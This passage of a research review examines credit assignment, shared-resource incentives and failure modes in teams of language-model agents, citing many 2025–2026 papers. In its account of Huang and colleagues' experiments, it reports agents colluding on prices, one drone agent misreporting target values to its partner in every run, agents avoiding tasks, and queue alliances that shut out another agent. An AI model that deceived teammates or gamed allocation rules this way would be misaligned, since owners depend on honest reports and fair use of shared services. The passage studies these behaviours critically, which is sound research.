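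The results are less convincing in ChatDev, a simulated software company. When the agents built a body-mass calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made three of the six bug fixes. It received 25% of the reward, the same as the chief technology officer, whose recorded contribution was two decisions. Hua and colleagues' measure of contribution put the programmer between 30.9% and 47.1% and the technology officer between 5.0% and 11.7%. They still consider the allocation fair overall, since most roles came within 6 percentage points of their range. But the ranges are wide, and the measure counts lines, decisions, documents and fixes rather than estimating how the project would have gone without each role.

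While negotiating over a second program, the programmer argued that no app would exist without it. That was probably true, but in a company where each role depends on the others, several agents could make the same argument. Shapley-Coop's printed formula doesn't resolve this, because it averages what the full team would lose without the agent over all possible teams, and the average of a single repeated number is that number. In the locked room, each agent would claim 9, for a total of 18, with only 9 to share. The correct formula also needs the value of the smaller teams, which the agents never observe at work.

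### Replacing one message or one line of a plan

Removing an agent shows what its presence was worth. To improve the agent, a developer also needs to know whether the message it wrote was better than others it could have written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate this with a method called C3:

1. Stop a run at the point where an agent is about to write a message.
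2. Have the agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
3. For each alternative, let the rest of the team finish the job one or more times.
4. Score each alternative on its average result minus the average result of the others.

Suppose an agent writes four alternative plans and the team finishes each one four times. Each plan's score is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three. If the first plan succeeds three times and the others once each, the first scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and each of the others scores about −0.17. The baseline is what the agent would typically have done, so nobody has to choose a default action. In Zhang's survey of May 2026, C3 is the only method that explicitly estimates this kind of credit for single messages.

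Chen and colleagues trained a team of two Qwen3-4B agents, one that writes a plan and one that writes a solution. On MATH500, the team scored 82.8% when trained with C3, 74.5% with a reward shared by the whole run, and 69.3% with a trained model that predicts the value of each step. On two easier benchmarks, C3 and the shared reward scored about the same. These tests limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.26 points on average and the predicting model by 1.17, so part of the large gain on MATH500 may come from learning to fit the tighter limit.

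C3 also takes little compute when the chain is short. Two plans with four solutions each require 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs of both agents require 16. In the longer-limit setting, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the method with the predicting model.

The method works much less well in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative opening messages in the same order. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The main reason is that the alternatives' true values varied about 25 times less in the ten-agent chain than in the two-agent one, while the noise only doubled. By the same noise model, ranking the ten-agent chain's opening messages as reliably as the two-agent chain's would take roughly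 50 times as many reruns. The first agent in the ten-agent chain was a reader whose exact wording hardly mattered, so there was little to give credit for, but a decision that mattered a lot would still be easy to detect.

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an orchestrator, which writes a plan listing each agent's duty, the size of its model and whose output it receives. During training, COLLATOR changes one of these fields. The edit can delete a connection between two agents, replace a specific duty with a generic one, or move an agent to a smaller model. COLLATOR then runs the edited plan, compares its reward with the original plan's, and adjusts the orchestrator only on the words in the edited field.

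Compared with training on whole plans only, this raised accuracy by 1.24 points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), 0.92 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.79 on AQuA (algebra), where the gain amounts to about two questions. The reduction in the workers' token use is more impressive, at 15.5%, 10.2% and 31.7% respectively. This makes sense because the reward includes a bonus for economy and every edit simplifies the plan. The comparisons can teach the orchestrator that a connection or a larger model isn't worth using, but they never test whether adding one would help.

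### The default action and the cost of reruns

The proof that difference rewards align agents with the owner holds for any default action, but the size of the rewards depends on which default the developer picks. Suppose the helpdesk owner compares the result with each agent to the result without it. No ticket gets solved if either agent is missing, so when both do well each earns 90, and the rewards total 180 for 90 solved tickets. The triage agent still earns 20 more for gathering details than for forwarding at once, so it still has an incentive to gather them. But an owner who used these rewards to decide which agent to keep or upgrade would learn only that the workflow needs both.

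Removing an agent from a language-model team can also disrupt the agents that come after it. They may fail only because they receive an empty message, which they would never see in normal operation. Chen and colleagues show that this shifts the credit of all alternative messages at that point by the same amount, and that more reruns do not remove the shift. The alternatives are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between agents become unreliable. Yang and colleagues mention two defaults besides silence, an older frozen model and a masked output. A frozen model seems better for comparing agents, because the rest of the team can still use its output.

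Reruns also require the developer to restore the situation exactly. C3 requires logging the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, along with the agents' memory and each decision about who acts next. This is easy for a mathematics problem, which has no hidden state. But if a helpdesk agent has already refunded a customer, restoring the text doesn't undo the refund, and the developer would need a simulated customer and payment system to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

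Larger teams need more computation. For a swarm of 100 sub-agents like Moonshot's, calculating one difference reward per sub-agent means 100 partial reruns of each job, and exact Shapley values would require evaluating about $10^{30}$ teams. SHARP can reduce the computation by scoring only a random share of the workers, but it was more accurate when it scored more of them. Testing an alternative to an earlier message also means repeating more of the job, from almost nothing for the last message to the whole job for the first. In the ten-agent chain, testing an alternative to the first message gave a result that was almost pure noise.

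## Many agents using one limited service

When agents interfere with each other only by using up the same service, a formula for the load can replace expensive reruns of the job as a way to find out how one agent affects the others. Suppose several agents call a search tool through one account that allows a fixed number of calls per minute. An agent whose call fails tries again at once, because that gives it the best chance of finishing its own task. If all the agents do this, the retries use up the limit and all their work stops.

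Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, treat this as a congestion game, in which a resource becomes less useful to everyone as total use grows. Each of $n$ agents requests an amount $x_i$ of a service with capacity $C$. If $X$ is the sum of the requests, agent $i$ scores

$$R_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\, X - C).$$

Here $\beta$, which is greater than 1, is the damage that one unit of excess demand does to the whole group. Each agent bears an equal share of that damage.

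Take five agents, a capacity of 20 calls and $\beta = 1.6$. If each makes 4 calls, each scores 4. An agent that makes a fifth call gains 1 and loses 0.32, so it comes out 0.68 ahead. The other four also lose 0.32 each, so the group's total falls by 0.6. The next extra call has the same effect, and so does every one after it. If an agent can make at most 8 calls, all five will make 8, and each will score only 1.6. (This is a potential game too, but the function that the agents push upwards counts the damage as $\beta/n$ per excess call instead of $\beta$.)

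### How much weight on the group

Mumcu and Yilmaz's remedy is to have each agent choose its action by a mixture of its own score and the group's average score:

$$U_i = (1-\lambda)R_i + \lambda\,\frac{W}{n}, \qquad W = \sum_j R_j.$$

This is a mixed-motive utility of the kind that Hao and colleagues describe, with $\lambda$ as the weight on the team payoff. When the service is overloaded, one more call changes $R_i$ by $1-\beta/n$ and $W$ by $1-\beta$. Multiplied by $n$, the effect on $U_i$ is

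$$(1-\lambda)(n-\beta) + \lambda(1-\beta) = (n-\beta) - \lambda(n-1).$$

The agent therefore has no reason to add to an overload once

$$\lambda \ge \lambda^* = \frac{n-\beta}{n-1}.$$

| Number of agents | $\lambda^*$ if $\beta = 1.6$ | $\lambda^*$ if $\beta = 3$ | Weight on each other agent's score, relative to its own ($\beta = 1.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
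| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

With 100 agents and $\beta = 1.6$, an agent can put at most 0.6% of the weight on its own score. This limit is so low partly because an agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it causes, and partly because the formula divides the group's welfare by the number of agents, which is only a choice of notation. As the last column shows, an agent in a large group has to count another agent's loss at about 62% of its own, so it doesn't have to be nearly selfless. This figure never rises above $1/\beta$. If the formula used $W$ instead of $W/n$, a weight of 0.625 on $W$ would be enough for a group of any size.

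The threshold controls the total but not how the agents divide it. Each agent gains from another call only while the total is below capacity, so any set of requests that adds up to 20 is an equilibrium, including 8, 8, 4, 0 and 0.

### What the experiments tested

Mumcu and Yilmaz simulated five agents with a capacity of 20 over 20 rounds, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They tested five small models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. With $\beta = 1.6$, overload was frequent at low $\lambda$ and fell most sharply near the predicted value of 0.85. Overload declined gradually with some models, but with others it occurred in almost every round and then fell abruptly. Welfare rose over the same range, and total use stayed close to capacity. For Phi-3.5-mini, raising $\beta$ to 3 moved the drop in overload to $\lambda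 = 0.5$, as predicted.

In these runs, the models only proposed possible requests, and a formula scored the proposals and picked one. The formula estimated the group's welfare by calculating the load and damage that would result if the other agents' next requests matched a moving average of past requests. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works with imperfect proposals, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model would hold back if prompted to care about the other agents.

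The formula also differed from the one in the theorem. An agent's private score was its request divided by the largest allowed request, $x_{\max}$, with no deduction for overload, and the group score was predicted welfare divided by a fixed reference value, such as the capacity. With capacity as the reference, and ignoring the limits that keep the group score between 0 and 1, the threshold for this rule is

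$$\lambda \ge \frac{C}{C + (\beta-1)\,x_{\max}}.$$

If the largest request is 10, the formula gives 0.77 for $\beta = 1.6$ and 0.5 for $\beta = 3$. These are close to the theorem's values, but the formula does not include the number of agents. The experiments used only groups of five, and this rule could not have properly tested the effect of group size anyway. The experiments did not include retries against a real rate limit, which were only an illustration.

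### Setting the weight, and ignoring it

A company that runs all the agents can set $\lambda$, but it has to know $n$ and $\beta$. With $\beta = 1.6$, a weight of 0.9 is enough for seven agents but not eight, so an orchestrator that creates one more sub-agent could push all of them back into overload. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoids this and has no drawback in this game. In practice, though, an agent with no weight on its own task depends entirely on its estimate of the group's welfare, which Mumcu and Yilmaz admit may be noisy or late. They also leave open how to set different weights for agents with different roles.

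Suppose one of the five agents ignores the weight and always makes 8 calls. The other four stop adding calls when the total reaches 20, so they have 12 to share, or 3 each if they split them evenly. The service stays up, but the selfish agent scores 8 and the considerate ones score 3 each. All five could have scored 4. With three selfish agents, the load is 24 even if the other two make no calls. The selfish agents then score 6.72 each and the considerate ones −1.28.

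An owner with only one of the agents would gain by setting the weight it gives to other agents' interests to zero. A developer who keeps the agents with the best individual scores would unintentionally get the same result, by discarding the agents that give weight to others. The remedy is therefore safest when one owner controls every agent and judges them by the group's result.

### Quotas, charges and queues

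The price of anarchy measures how much welfare a group can lose when its members act selfishly. It is the ratio of welfare in the worst equilibrium to the best achievable welfare. In the game above, the five agents reach a total of 8 out of a possible 20, so the ratio is 0.4. Without a cap on requests, the ratio can get arbitrarily bad.

The rules of the service can limit how much total value is lost when agents act selfishly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the Kelly mechanism, in which agents bid for a divisible resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. The price per unit is the total of the bids divided by the capacity. The shares can't add up to more than the capacity, and according to earlier work the paper cites, selfish bidding still achieves at least three quarters of the best total value.

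A badly chosen allocation rule can encourage overuse. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power. Each round, an agent could request between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total requested, $S$, exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by $(20/S)^2$. Each agent therefore gets 4 teraflops if all five request 4, but only 2 if all five request 8.

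Requesting more always gets an agent more, despite this apparent deterrent. If one agent requests 8 while the rest request 4, it receives 5.6 and the others receive 2.8 each. If it requests 4 while the rest request 8, it receives 1.2 instead of the 2 it would get by requesting 8. The only equilibrium is for every agent to request 8, which wastes half the server's capacity.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, each over five rounds. The first prioritized the agent's own quality, the second prioritized avoiding the cutback, and the third mentioned both goals without ranking them. The second and third led to less waste than the first, but none eliminated it, even though the agents received a report on the cutbacks every round. Some agents never lowered their requests. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts are not enough and that such systems may need hard limits.

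A quota of 4 units per agent would end this contest because agents would gain nothing by asking for more. But a fixed quota can waste capacity. If one agent needs only 1 unit, the other four could use 4.75 each, so the server should redistribute any unused units. The owner also has to choose what to limit. Agents can get around a limit on request size by splitting their requests, as the stock agent did with its orders in the retail scenario, and an orchestrator can get around a per-agent limit by creating more sub-agents. A limit on each job's total use avoids both problems.

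Charges are more flexible than quotas, since an agent with urgent work can accept the charge and make more calls. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's game, an extra call during an overload gains the agent that makes it less than 1 point, whatever the size of the group. Deducting 1 point for every call made during an overload is always enough to deter such calls, whereas $\lambda$ has to rise with each new agent. But the deduction works only if it lowers a score that the agent is trying to raise or comes out of a budget that the agent can exhaust, while a quota works even on an agent that ignores its score.

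Queues prevent overload by serving one request at a time, but the order still has to be decided. Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents, A, B and C, that were each trying to run the same job on one graphics processor. The job had a 6-hour stage and a 4-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost \$30 each, and later hours cost \$150 each. Every agent started with \$180 and earned \$500 for completing the first stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could go to the back of the queue to move another agent to the front.

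In four of six trials, A used this power for C after its first stage, but it never did so for B. C used it for A in four of the six. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B never finished. When each move carried a fee of \$80, A and C cooperated only temporarily, and Huang and colleagues counted fewer failures of this kind.

The paper presents the alliance as harmful, but under its own rules the alliance finishes more jobs than a plain queue would. If A, B and C each run their first stage in turn, only 2 cheap hours remain. The second stage then costs \$600, which none of them has, so no job gets done. The alliance finishes two jobs, the most that 20 cheap hours allow. With the fee, A finishes and C does not. B is certainly treated unfairly, but an owner who wants completed jobs should prefer the version without the fee.

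Buying more capacity also helps. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven very small models competed for a resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they had. Overload fell almost to zero when the resource was plentiful. When capacity is scarce, owners shouldn't count on agents to restrain themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) finds that language-model agents coordinate no better than people or simple programs.

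### Other ways of exploiting the rules

Huang and colleagues ran four more experiments on agents that follow their own incentives.

| Situation | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices | Three sellers with a unit cost of 10 compete for ten rounds, and the lowest price wins | Collusion in 1 of 5 runs with a plain prompt, 0 of 5 with advice to think long-term, 3 of 5 with a patient persona as well |
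| Choosing tasks | Three agents have five rounds to claim three required steps | Failure in 4 of 12 runs, and in 5 of 6 when one or two steps paid very badly |
| Passing on information | One drone knows the value of each target and reports it to another, which chooses first | Misreporting in all 8 runs, affecting 56.2% of values on average |
| Bargaining | A supplier receives varying amounts of information about the buyer | The supplier took up to 56% of the available surplus in one set-up and 68% in the other |

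There were too few runs to compare prompts reliably. Huang and colleagues counted sellers as colluding if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, but did not test whether sellers punished undercutting. In the bargaining experiment, 56% is close to an even split, even though the supplier knew the buyer's limit. More strikingly, in one set-up, a supplier that knew only that the buyer was desperate hardly ever reached a deal.

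Misreporting is the most consistent result, but it may not have lowered the team's score much. The drones were supposed to maximize the team's score first and their own second. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, the labels for the true and reported values seem to be swapped, because as printed, the lying drone ends up with the worse targets. If the labels are switched, the lying drone keeps the best target in each round and leads its partner to the second best. The team then gets the highest possible total in all four rounds, and the lies affect only how the drones split the points.

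Task avoidance harmed the system because the project failed whenever a step went unclaimed. Warning the agents of this seemed to help when the steps were not too unequal. One of six runs failed with the warning, compared with three of six without it. But the prompt also included the warning in the runs with very unattractive steps, and nearly all of those failed. Raising the reward for those steps would be the obvious fix, but Huang and colleagues did not try it.

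### Paying agents to contribute

In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) take up the opposite of overuse, which is doing too little for something that benefits everyone. Economists call this a public-goods game. In their version, MAC-SPGG, language models answer a question one after another, and the last answer counts. Agent $i$ receives

$$-\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}F - P\cdot\mathbf{1}(F<B) + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,F,$$

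where $\ell_i$ is the cost of its work, $F$ is the score of the final answer, $\rho$ sets the size of the shared benefit, and $P$ is a penalty if $F$ falls short of a target $B$. The last term is the new part. It pays each agent for the quality of its own output, $c_i$, multiplied by the team's result.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, the target is 0.6 and the final answer scores 0.9. An agent whose own output scores 0.8 gets a bonus of 0.6, and one whose output scores 0.2 gets 0.15. An agent therefore gains from producing the better output as long as doing so lowers the rest of its reward by less than 0.45, even before counting the output's effect on the final answer.

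Liang and colleagues prove that if $\rho$, $\gamma$ and $P$ are large enough, there is exactly one equilibrium that holds up at every turn in the sequence, and in it every agent contributes and the team meets its target. This result depends heavily on their conditions. Workers in Holmstrom's model shirk because their share of the benefit is smaller than the cost of their effort, and the first condition rules that out by requiring the share, $\rho/n$, to be larger than the cost. If scores run from 0 to 1, the condition on the bonus then holds even when the bonus is zero. The bonus may still matter for early agents, which affect the final answer only through the later ones. Liang and colleagues also assume that a language model always contributes something, but the idle reasoner in ReMA returned blank replies.

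The experiments used SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in that order. Training adjusted a controller that sets how each model generates its answer. The table gives accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and on the MMLU and GSM8K benchmarks.

| Method | HumanEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, given worked examples | 72.6 | 70 | 92 |
| Majority vote | not applicable | 71 | 84 |
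| MAC-SPGG, each agent sees the previous answer | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| MAC-SPGG, each agent sees all earlier answers | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

Neither version beats the best single model on all three. Liang and colleagues also compared teams with and without their mechanism. For three copies of Qwen3-8B that each saw only the previous answer, the mechanism raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 94%. But one copy working alone, without examples, scores 89%, so 12 of those 17 points make up for what the team had lost by working in sequence. Because the comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off, it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus for individual contributions. That would require comparison with a team trained in the same way on a plain shared reward.

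The order of the agents mattered at least as much as the incentives. The trained teams scored 61% to 72% on GSM8K when the smallest model was last, and 90% to 96% in every other order.

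## Workflows in which every step passes its own check and the result fails

In the teams that Liang and colleagues trained, a weak final agent could spoil good work. An early agent can also do everything its prompt asks and still mislead later agents. Suppose a triage agent has to summarize each ticket in two sentences. It writes two clear, accurate sentences that pass a check of the summary alone, but they leave out the customer's software version, so the solver fixes the wrong problem.

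The triage agent has no private score in this example, so it isn't clear whether its objective differs from the owner's or it just didn't know what the solver needed. Two papers from May 2026 give different answers.

### Judging a prompt by its effect on the next agent

In *MASPO*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as one of objectives and call it local-global misalignment. Their method rewrites the prompts of all the agents in a workflow without changing any model's weights. Most of their tests use a chain of four Qwen3-8B agents: a solver, a critic, a second solver and a second critic. A stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads examples of one agent's work, proposes new prompts for that agent and judges the results.

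To judge a new prompt, MASPO runs the workflow with the old prompt and the new one on the same ten questions. For each question, Gemini compares the two versions of the agent's own output, of the next agents' outputs and of the final answer. The score is

$$R = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B}\bigl(0.4\,L_k + 0.4\,N_k + 0.2\,G_k\bigr),$$

where $B$ is the batch of questions. $L_k$ is 1 if the agent's own output improved and 0 if it didn't, $N_k$ is the share of the next agents whose outputs improved, and $G_k$ is 1 if the final answer improved. This takes no answer key, so an owner can use it on unlabelled questions. Wang and colleagues used a pool of 50.

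Suppose one new prompt improves the agent's own output on eight of the ten questions, the next agent's output on five and the final answer on four. It scores 0.32 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.60. Another prompt improves them on six, seven and six questions, and scores 0.24 + 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.64. An owner who looked only at the agent's own output would keep the worse of the two. (The last term resembles a difference reward whose default is the old prompt, except that it ignores the size of the improvement.)

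MASPO improves one agent's prompt for three steps, moves on to the next agent, and goes through the whole chain three times. When it returns to an agent, it scores that agent's saved prompts again, because the text that reaches the agent has since changed. Without this rescoring, average accuracy fell from 70.39 to 68.53.

MASPO also collects questions on which the agent's own output improved but the next agent's output or the final answer did not. Wang and colleagues call these misalignment cases. MASPO stores them and adds up to three to later batches, so that Gemini has them as input when it proposes the next prompt. Gemini is meant to identify why output that looked good didn't help and write a prompt that prevents the problem.

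The definition doesn't quite match that idea because it doesn't require the system to fail. Gemini has to choose one of the two answers even when both are right, so a question that the team answers correctly both times can still count as a misalignment case. If all three comparisons were coin flips, 37.5% of questions would count. Wang and colleagues report that the rate of misalignment cases falls as MASPO improves the prompts, but this rate doesn't measure how often the system fails.

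The other reason is that the "local" comparison isn't very local, because for mathematics and reasoning tasks Gemini is told to judge which output is more likely to lead the system to the correct final answer. A misalignment case is therefore one in which Gemini predicted that an output would help and it didn't. Such cases help identify bad handovers, but they don't show that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own.

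### How much the wider score adds

The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. SPO is an existing method that improves each prompt in isolation, and TPE searches a fixed pool of prompts. In the hierarchical workflow, several agents answer in parallel and another combines their answers.

| Method | Chain of four agents | Hierarchical workflow |
|---|---|---|
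| Original prompts | 65.31 | 68.32 |
| TPE | 66.49 | 68.47 |
| SPO | 66.56 | 69.01 |
| MASPO | 70.39 | 71.05 |

Wang and colleagues highlight a 2.9-point gain, which is the average of MASPO's leads over SPO in the two workflows. In the chain, SPO scored 67.86 when allowed as many Gemini calls as MASPO, still 2.5 points behind.

Much of the improvement is unrelated to coordination. MASPO's search method raises the score of a single agent, which has no peers to mislead, from 65.27 with a plain prompt to 68.87. The optimized chain of four agents scores only 1.5 points higher than the optimized single agent.

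Wang and colleagues removed the next-agent and final-answer terms from the score together, and the chain's average fell from 70.39 to 67.77. They did not test removing any term alone. They also tried eleven combinations of weights, with every weight at least 0.2, and the averages ranged from 68.25 to 70.39. Even the lowest of these is higher than the average when only the agent's own output is scored, so giving some weight to the effects on others seems to help. The evidence for the exact weights is weaker, because they chose the best of the eleven combinations on the same benchmarks that they report.

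The evidence for misalignment cases is even weaker. Without these cases, the team's average score fell by 0.7 points, but the whole loss came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where the team got 11 fewer right. On the other five benchmarks, the team did slightly better on average without the cases.

The quality of the judge matters a lot. When Qwen3-8B replaced Gemini, the chain scored 67.70, which erased about half of the gain over the original prompts. Gemini's prompts also helped other models, raising DeepSeek-V3 from 71.79 to 75.86 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.93 to 87.14. Some of these prompts contain detailed rules about answer format and common coding mistakes, which would help almost any model whether or not its objective matched the team's.

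### The rival diagnosis: agents that don't know their role

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, think many of these failures begin when an orchestrator creates the agents. They used CaptainAgent, a system in which an orchestrator invents roles such as "Geometry_Expert" for each task. In their view, an agent has to infer what its role requires from its prompt and whatever it sees of the run. If these provide little information about the role, the agent falls back on the generic aims it learned in training. Agents built on the same model share those aims, so they all start doing much the same thing.

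Ye and colleagues describe this role inference with Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be a type of utility, such as that of a strict verifier, and let $Y$ be everything the agent sees. Its belief about its role is

$$P(\theta \mid Y) \propto P(Y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta),$$

where the prior $P(\theta)$ comes from training. As an invented example, suppose training makes an agent nine times as likely to take itself for a solver as for a verifier. Its prompt is three times as likely for a verifier. The odds are then 9 to 3, so the agent still believes with 75% probability that it should solve the problem. If its prompt were 30 times as likely for a verifier, that probability would be 23%. Ye and colleagues call the first situation posterior collapse. They intend the model as a description of behaviour, not of what happens inside a language model.

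A step in a failed run is a decisive error if some other action at that step would have made the run succeed. Agentic misalignment here means that the agent chose the error because it looked best under its generic belief, while its actual role called for a different action.

The definition of a decisive error is very broad. In a run that ends with a written answer, the last step nearly always qualifies, because the last agent could have written the right answer. Explaining the failure therefore depends entirely on knowing why the agent chose the action, which a transcript doesn't show directly.

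### What the theorems assume

The main theorem says that agents with similar priors and similar evidence will behave similarly. Take two agents whose priors differ by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ and whose likelihoods, the terms $P(Y \mid \theta)$, differ by at most $\epsilon_\ell$. Suppose also that the evidence has a probability of at least $\zeta$ for both. Their beliefs then differ by at most

$$\delta = \kappa\,(2\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_\ell),$$

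where $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/\zeta$. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agents choose different actions with probability at most $\delta$. If their roles call for different actions, at least one of the agents is then wrong with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The step from beliefs to actions needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. Suppose one agent assigns a 51% probability to being a verifier and the other assigns 49%. Their beliefs differ by only 0.02, but if each does what suits its more likely role, one always verifies and the other always solves. The conclusion holds if one action is clearly better under both beliefs, or if the agents' random choices are suitably linked. According to a remark in the proof, weak evidence (a small $\zeta$) keeps beliefs close together, but a small $\zeta$ makes $\kappa$ larger, which loosens the bound.

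Another theorem limits what any agent can do with too little information. If the right action is equally likely to be any of $M$ actions, the probability of an error is at least

$$1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log M},$$

where $I$ is the information that the agent's evidence carries about the right action. With 16 possible actions and one bit of information, the agent errs at least half the time. With three bits, the bound drops to zero. Ye and colleagues infer that feedback can reduce errors only if it adds information about the right action. That is true of an agent that makes perfect use of its context. A language model doesn't, so repeating something already in its prompt may help too.

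They also show that informative feedback narrows an agent's belief and so reduces errors. This requires a utility that is linear in features of the action, normally distributed beliefs, and feedback that doesn't push the agent towards the wrong action on average.

### Feeding back evidence from the run

The remedy, Agentic Evidence Attribution (AEA), has a model read the transcript of a run. The model rates the collaboration from 1 to 5, names the agent that made the worst mistake and the step where it happened, gives a reason, and writes a revised prompt for that agent. The self-reflection version uses the agents' own model for this, while the other version uses AEA-4B, a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues trained AEA-4B on 1,531 runs, using labels that Claude 4 Opus proposed and five experts checked.

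These are the results with GPT-4o. DataBench asks questions about tables of data, and AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems in each set.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team | Team with self-reflection | Team with AEA-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 95.7 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| DataBench | 27.3 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Chemistry | 73.2 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Physics | 82.4 | 61.8 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
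| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

Across five models and six benchmarks, AEA-4B improved on the plain team in 26 of 30 comparisons, tied in three and did slightly worse in one. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms, such as five more problems solved on AIME 2024. In physics, a single GPT-4o agent still beats the team with feedback.

The most useful comparison is with feedback that contains no new information. On four of the benchmarks, simply trying again raised GPT-4o's average accuracy by 0.2 points, a generic message by 1.3, self-reflection by 0.5 and AEA-4B by 7.1. So the gain isn't just a second chance. (Ye and colleagues call these figures reductions in decisive errors, but they equal the changes in average accuracy. The last one uses a DataBench score of 35.0, where the main results give 31.2. With the lower score, the gain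 is 6.1 points.)

The experimenters also compared the team with feedback to a single agent, keeping the best of the agent's 15 attempts. The team scored 40.0 against 30.0 on AIME 2024 and 33.3 against 20.0 on AIME 2025, using about 12,100 tokens per task against 14,250. On DataBench, the team has two reported scores, one above the single agent's and one below it. The team's token count is only 6% higher than that of a team without feedback, which seems low if the workflow has to run again after the feedback, so the count may leave out the original run.

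It is much less certain whether AEA-4B helps by clarifying roles. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, it named the right agent 60.8% of the time but the right step only 32.7%, even though some of its training runs also came from Who&When. Most of the successful repairs printed by Ye and colleagues correct the content of an answer, such as a wrong radius or a misread table. In one, the feedback describes the agent's code as correct. In another, about the three most common types of chest pain in a dataset, the repaired answer lists the same three types as the original in a different order.

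In a separate test of roles, Ye and colleagues set up three agents on AIME 2024: one to solve the problem, one to check the solution without solving the problem again, and one to format the answer. GPT-4o judged what the agents actually did.

| Setting | Pairs of agents doing the same thing | Turns that match the agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 58.3% | 34.2% |
| Self-reflection | 47.1% | 42.8% |
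| AEA-4B | 29.5% | 59.6% |

This is the best evidence that agents drift into the same behaviour. But the roles weren't vague. The verifier was instructed not to solve the problem again, so an agent that did so had the information and didn't act on it. A conflict between the assigned role and an aim from training explains this at least as well as a lack of information does. Solving the problem again may not harm the team, because a second attempt at a hard problem can catch a mistake.

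Ye and colleagues also found that AEA-4B's gain grew with the number of agents, from 5.5 points with two or three agents to 11.1 with four or five and 16.7 with six or more. The last group contains only six tasks, so its 16.7-point gain is a single additional task solved. The lower accuracy of larger teams doesn't show that extra agents cause failures, because the orchestrator chose how many agents to create and probably created more for harder tasks.

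### What the failure counts show

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built their classification of failures, MAST, from transcripts rather than from a theory. Human annotators read runs from seven frameworks, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 modes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites counts from more than 200 runs, in which 41.77% of the failures were problems of specification, 36.94% were misalignment between agents and 21.30% were problems of verification. The conference version of the MAST paper has more than 1,600 annotated runs, and the shares are somewhat different.

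The large share for specification supports Ye and colleagues less than it seems to, because this group also includes agents that repeat steps or don't recognize that the task is finished. The failure mode closest to their diagnosis, disobeying a role specification, makes up only 1.5% of failures in the larger dataset of Cemri and colleagues. About two thirds of turns in the three-role test didn't match the role, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because that test counted every turn, including harmless ones, and used unusually strict roles.

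"Misalignment between agents" here means poor coordination, such as ignoring another agent's message or failing to ask for clarification. None of the 14 modes is a conflict of objectives. Such conflicts aren't necessarily rare, because an agent that leaves out a detail to save time can produce exactly the same transcript as one that didn't know the detail mattered.

Missing verification alone explains some failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later stages turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability because none of them checked whether the evidence had any substance. Other failures come from badly formatted output. In *MASLab* (2025), which compares many multi-agent methods, format errors caused most of the failures of one system running on a 14-billion-parameter model on two of three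 benchmarks. They made up 57.44% of its failures on mathematics problems and 52.89% on multiple-choice questions.

A single run can also fail for several reasons at once, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure.

### Telling a conflict from a lack of information

Ye and colleagues suggest a diagnostic: if AEA repairs a failed run, the agents lacked evidence, and if it doesn't, they probably lacked ability. The diagnostic omits a third possible cause, conflicting objectives. A revised prompt can give an agent new information and a new aim in the same sentence, so we can't tell from a successful repair which one fixed the run. MASPO has the same problem, because Gemini can change anything in the prompt.

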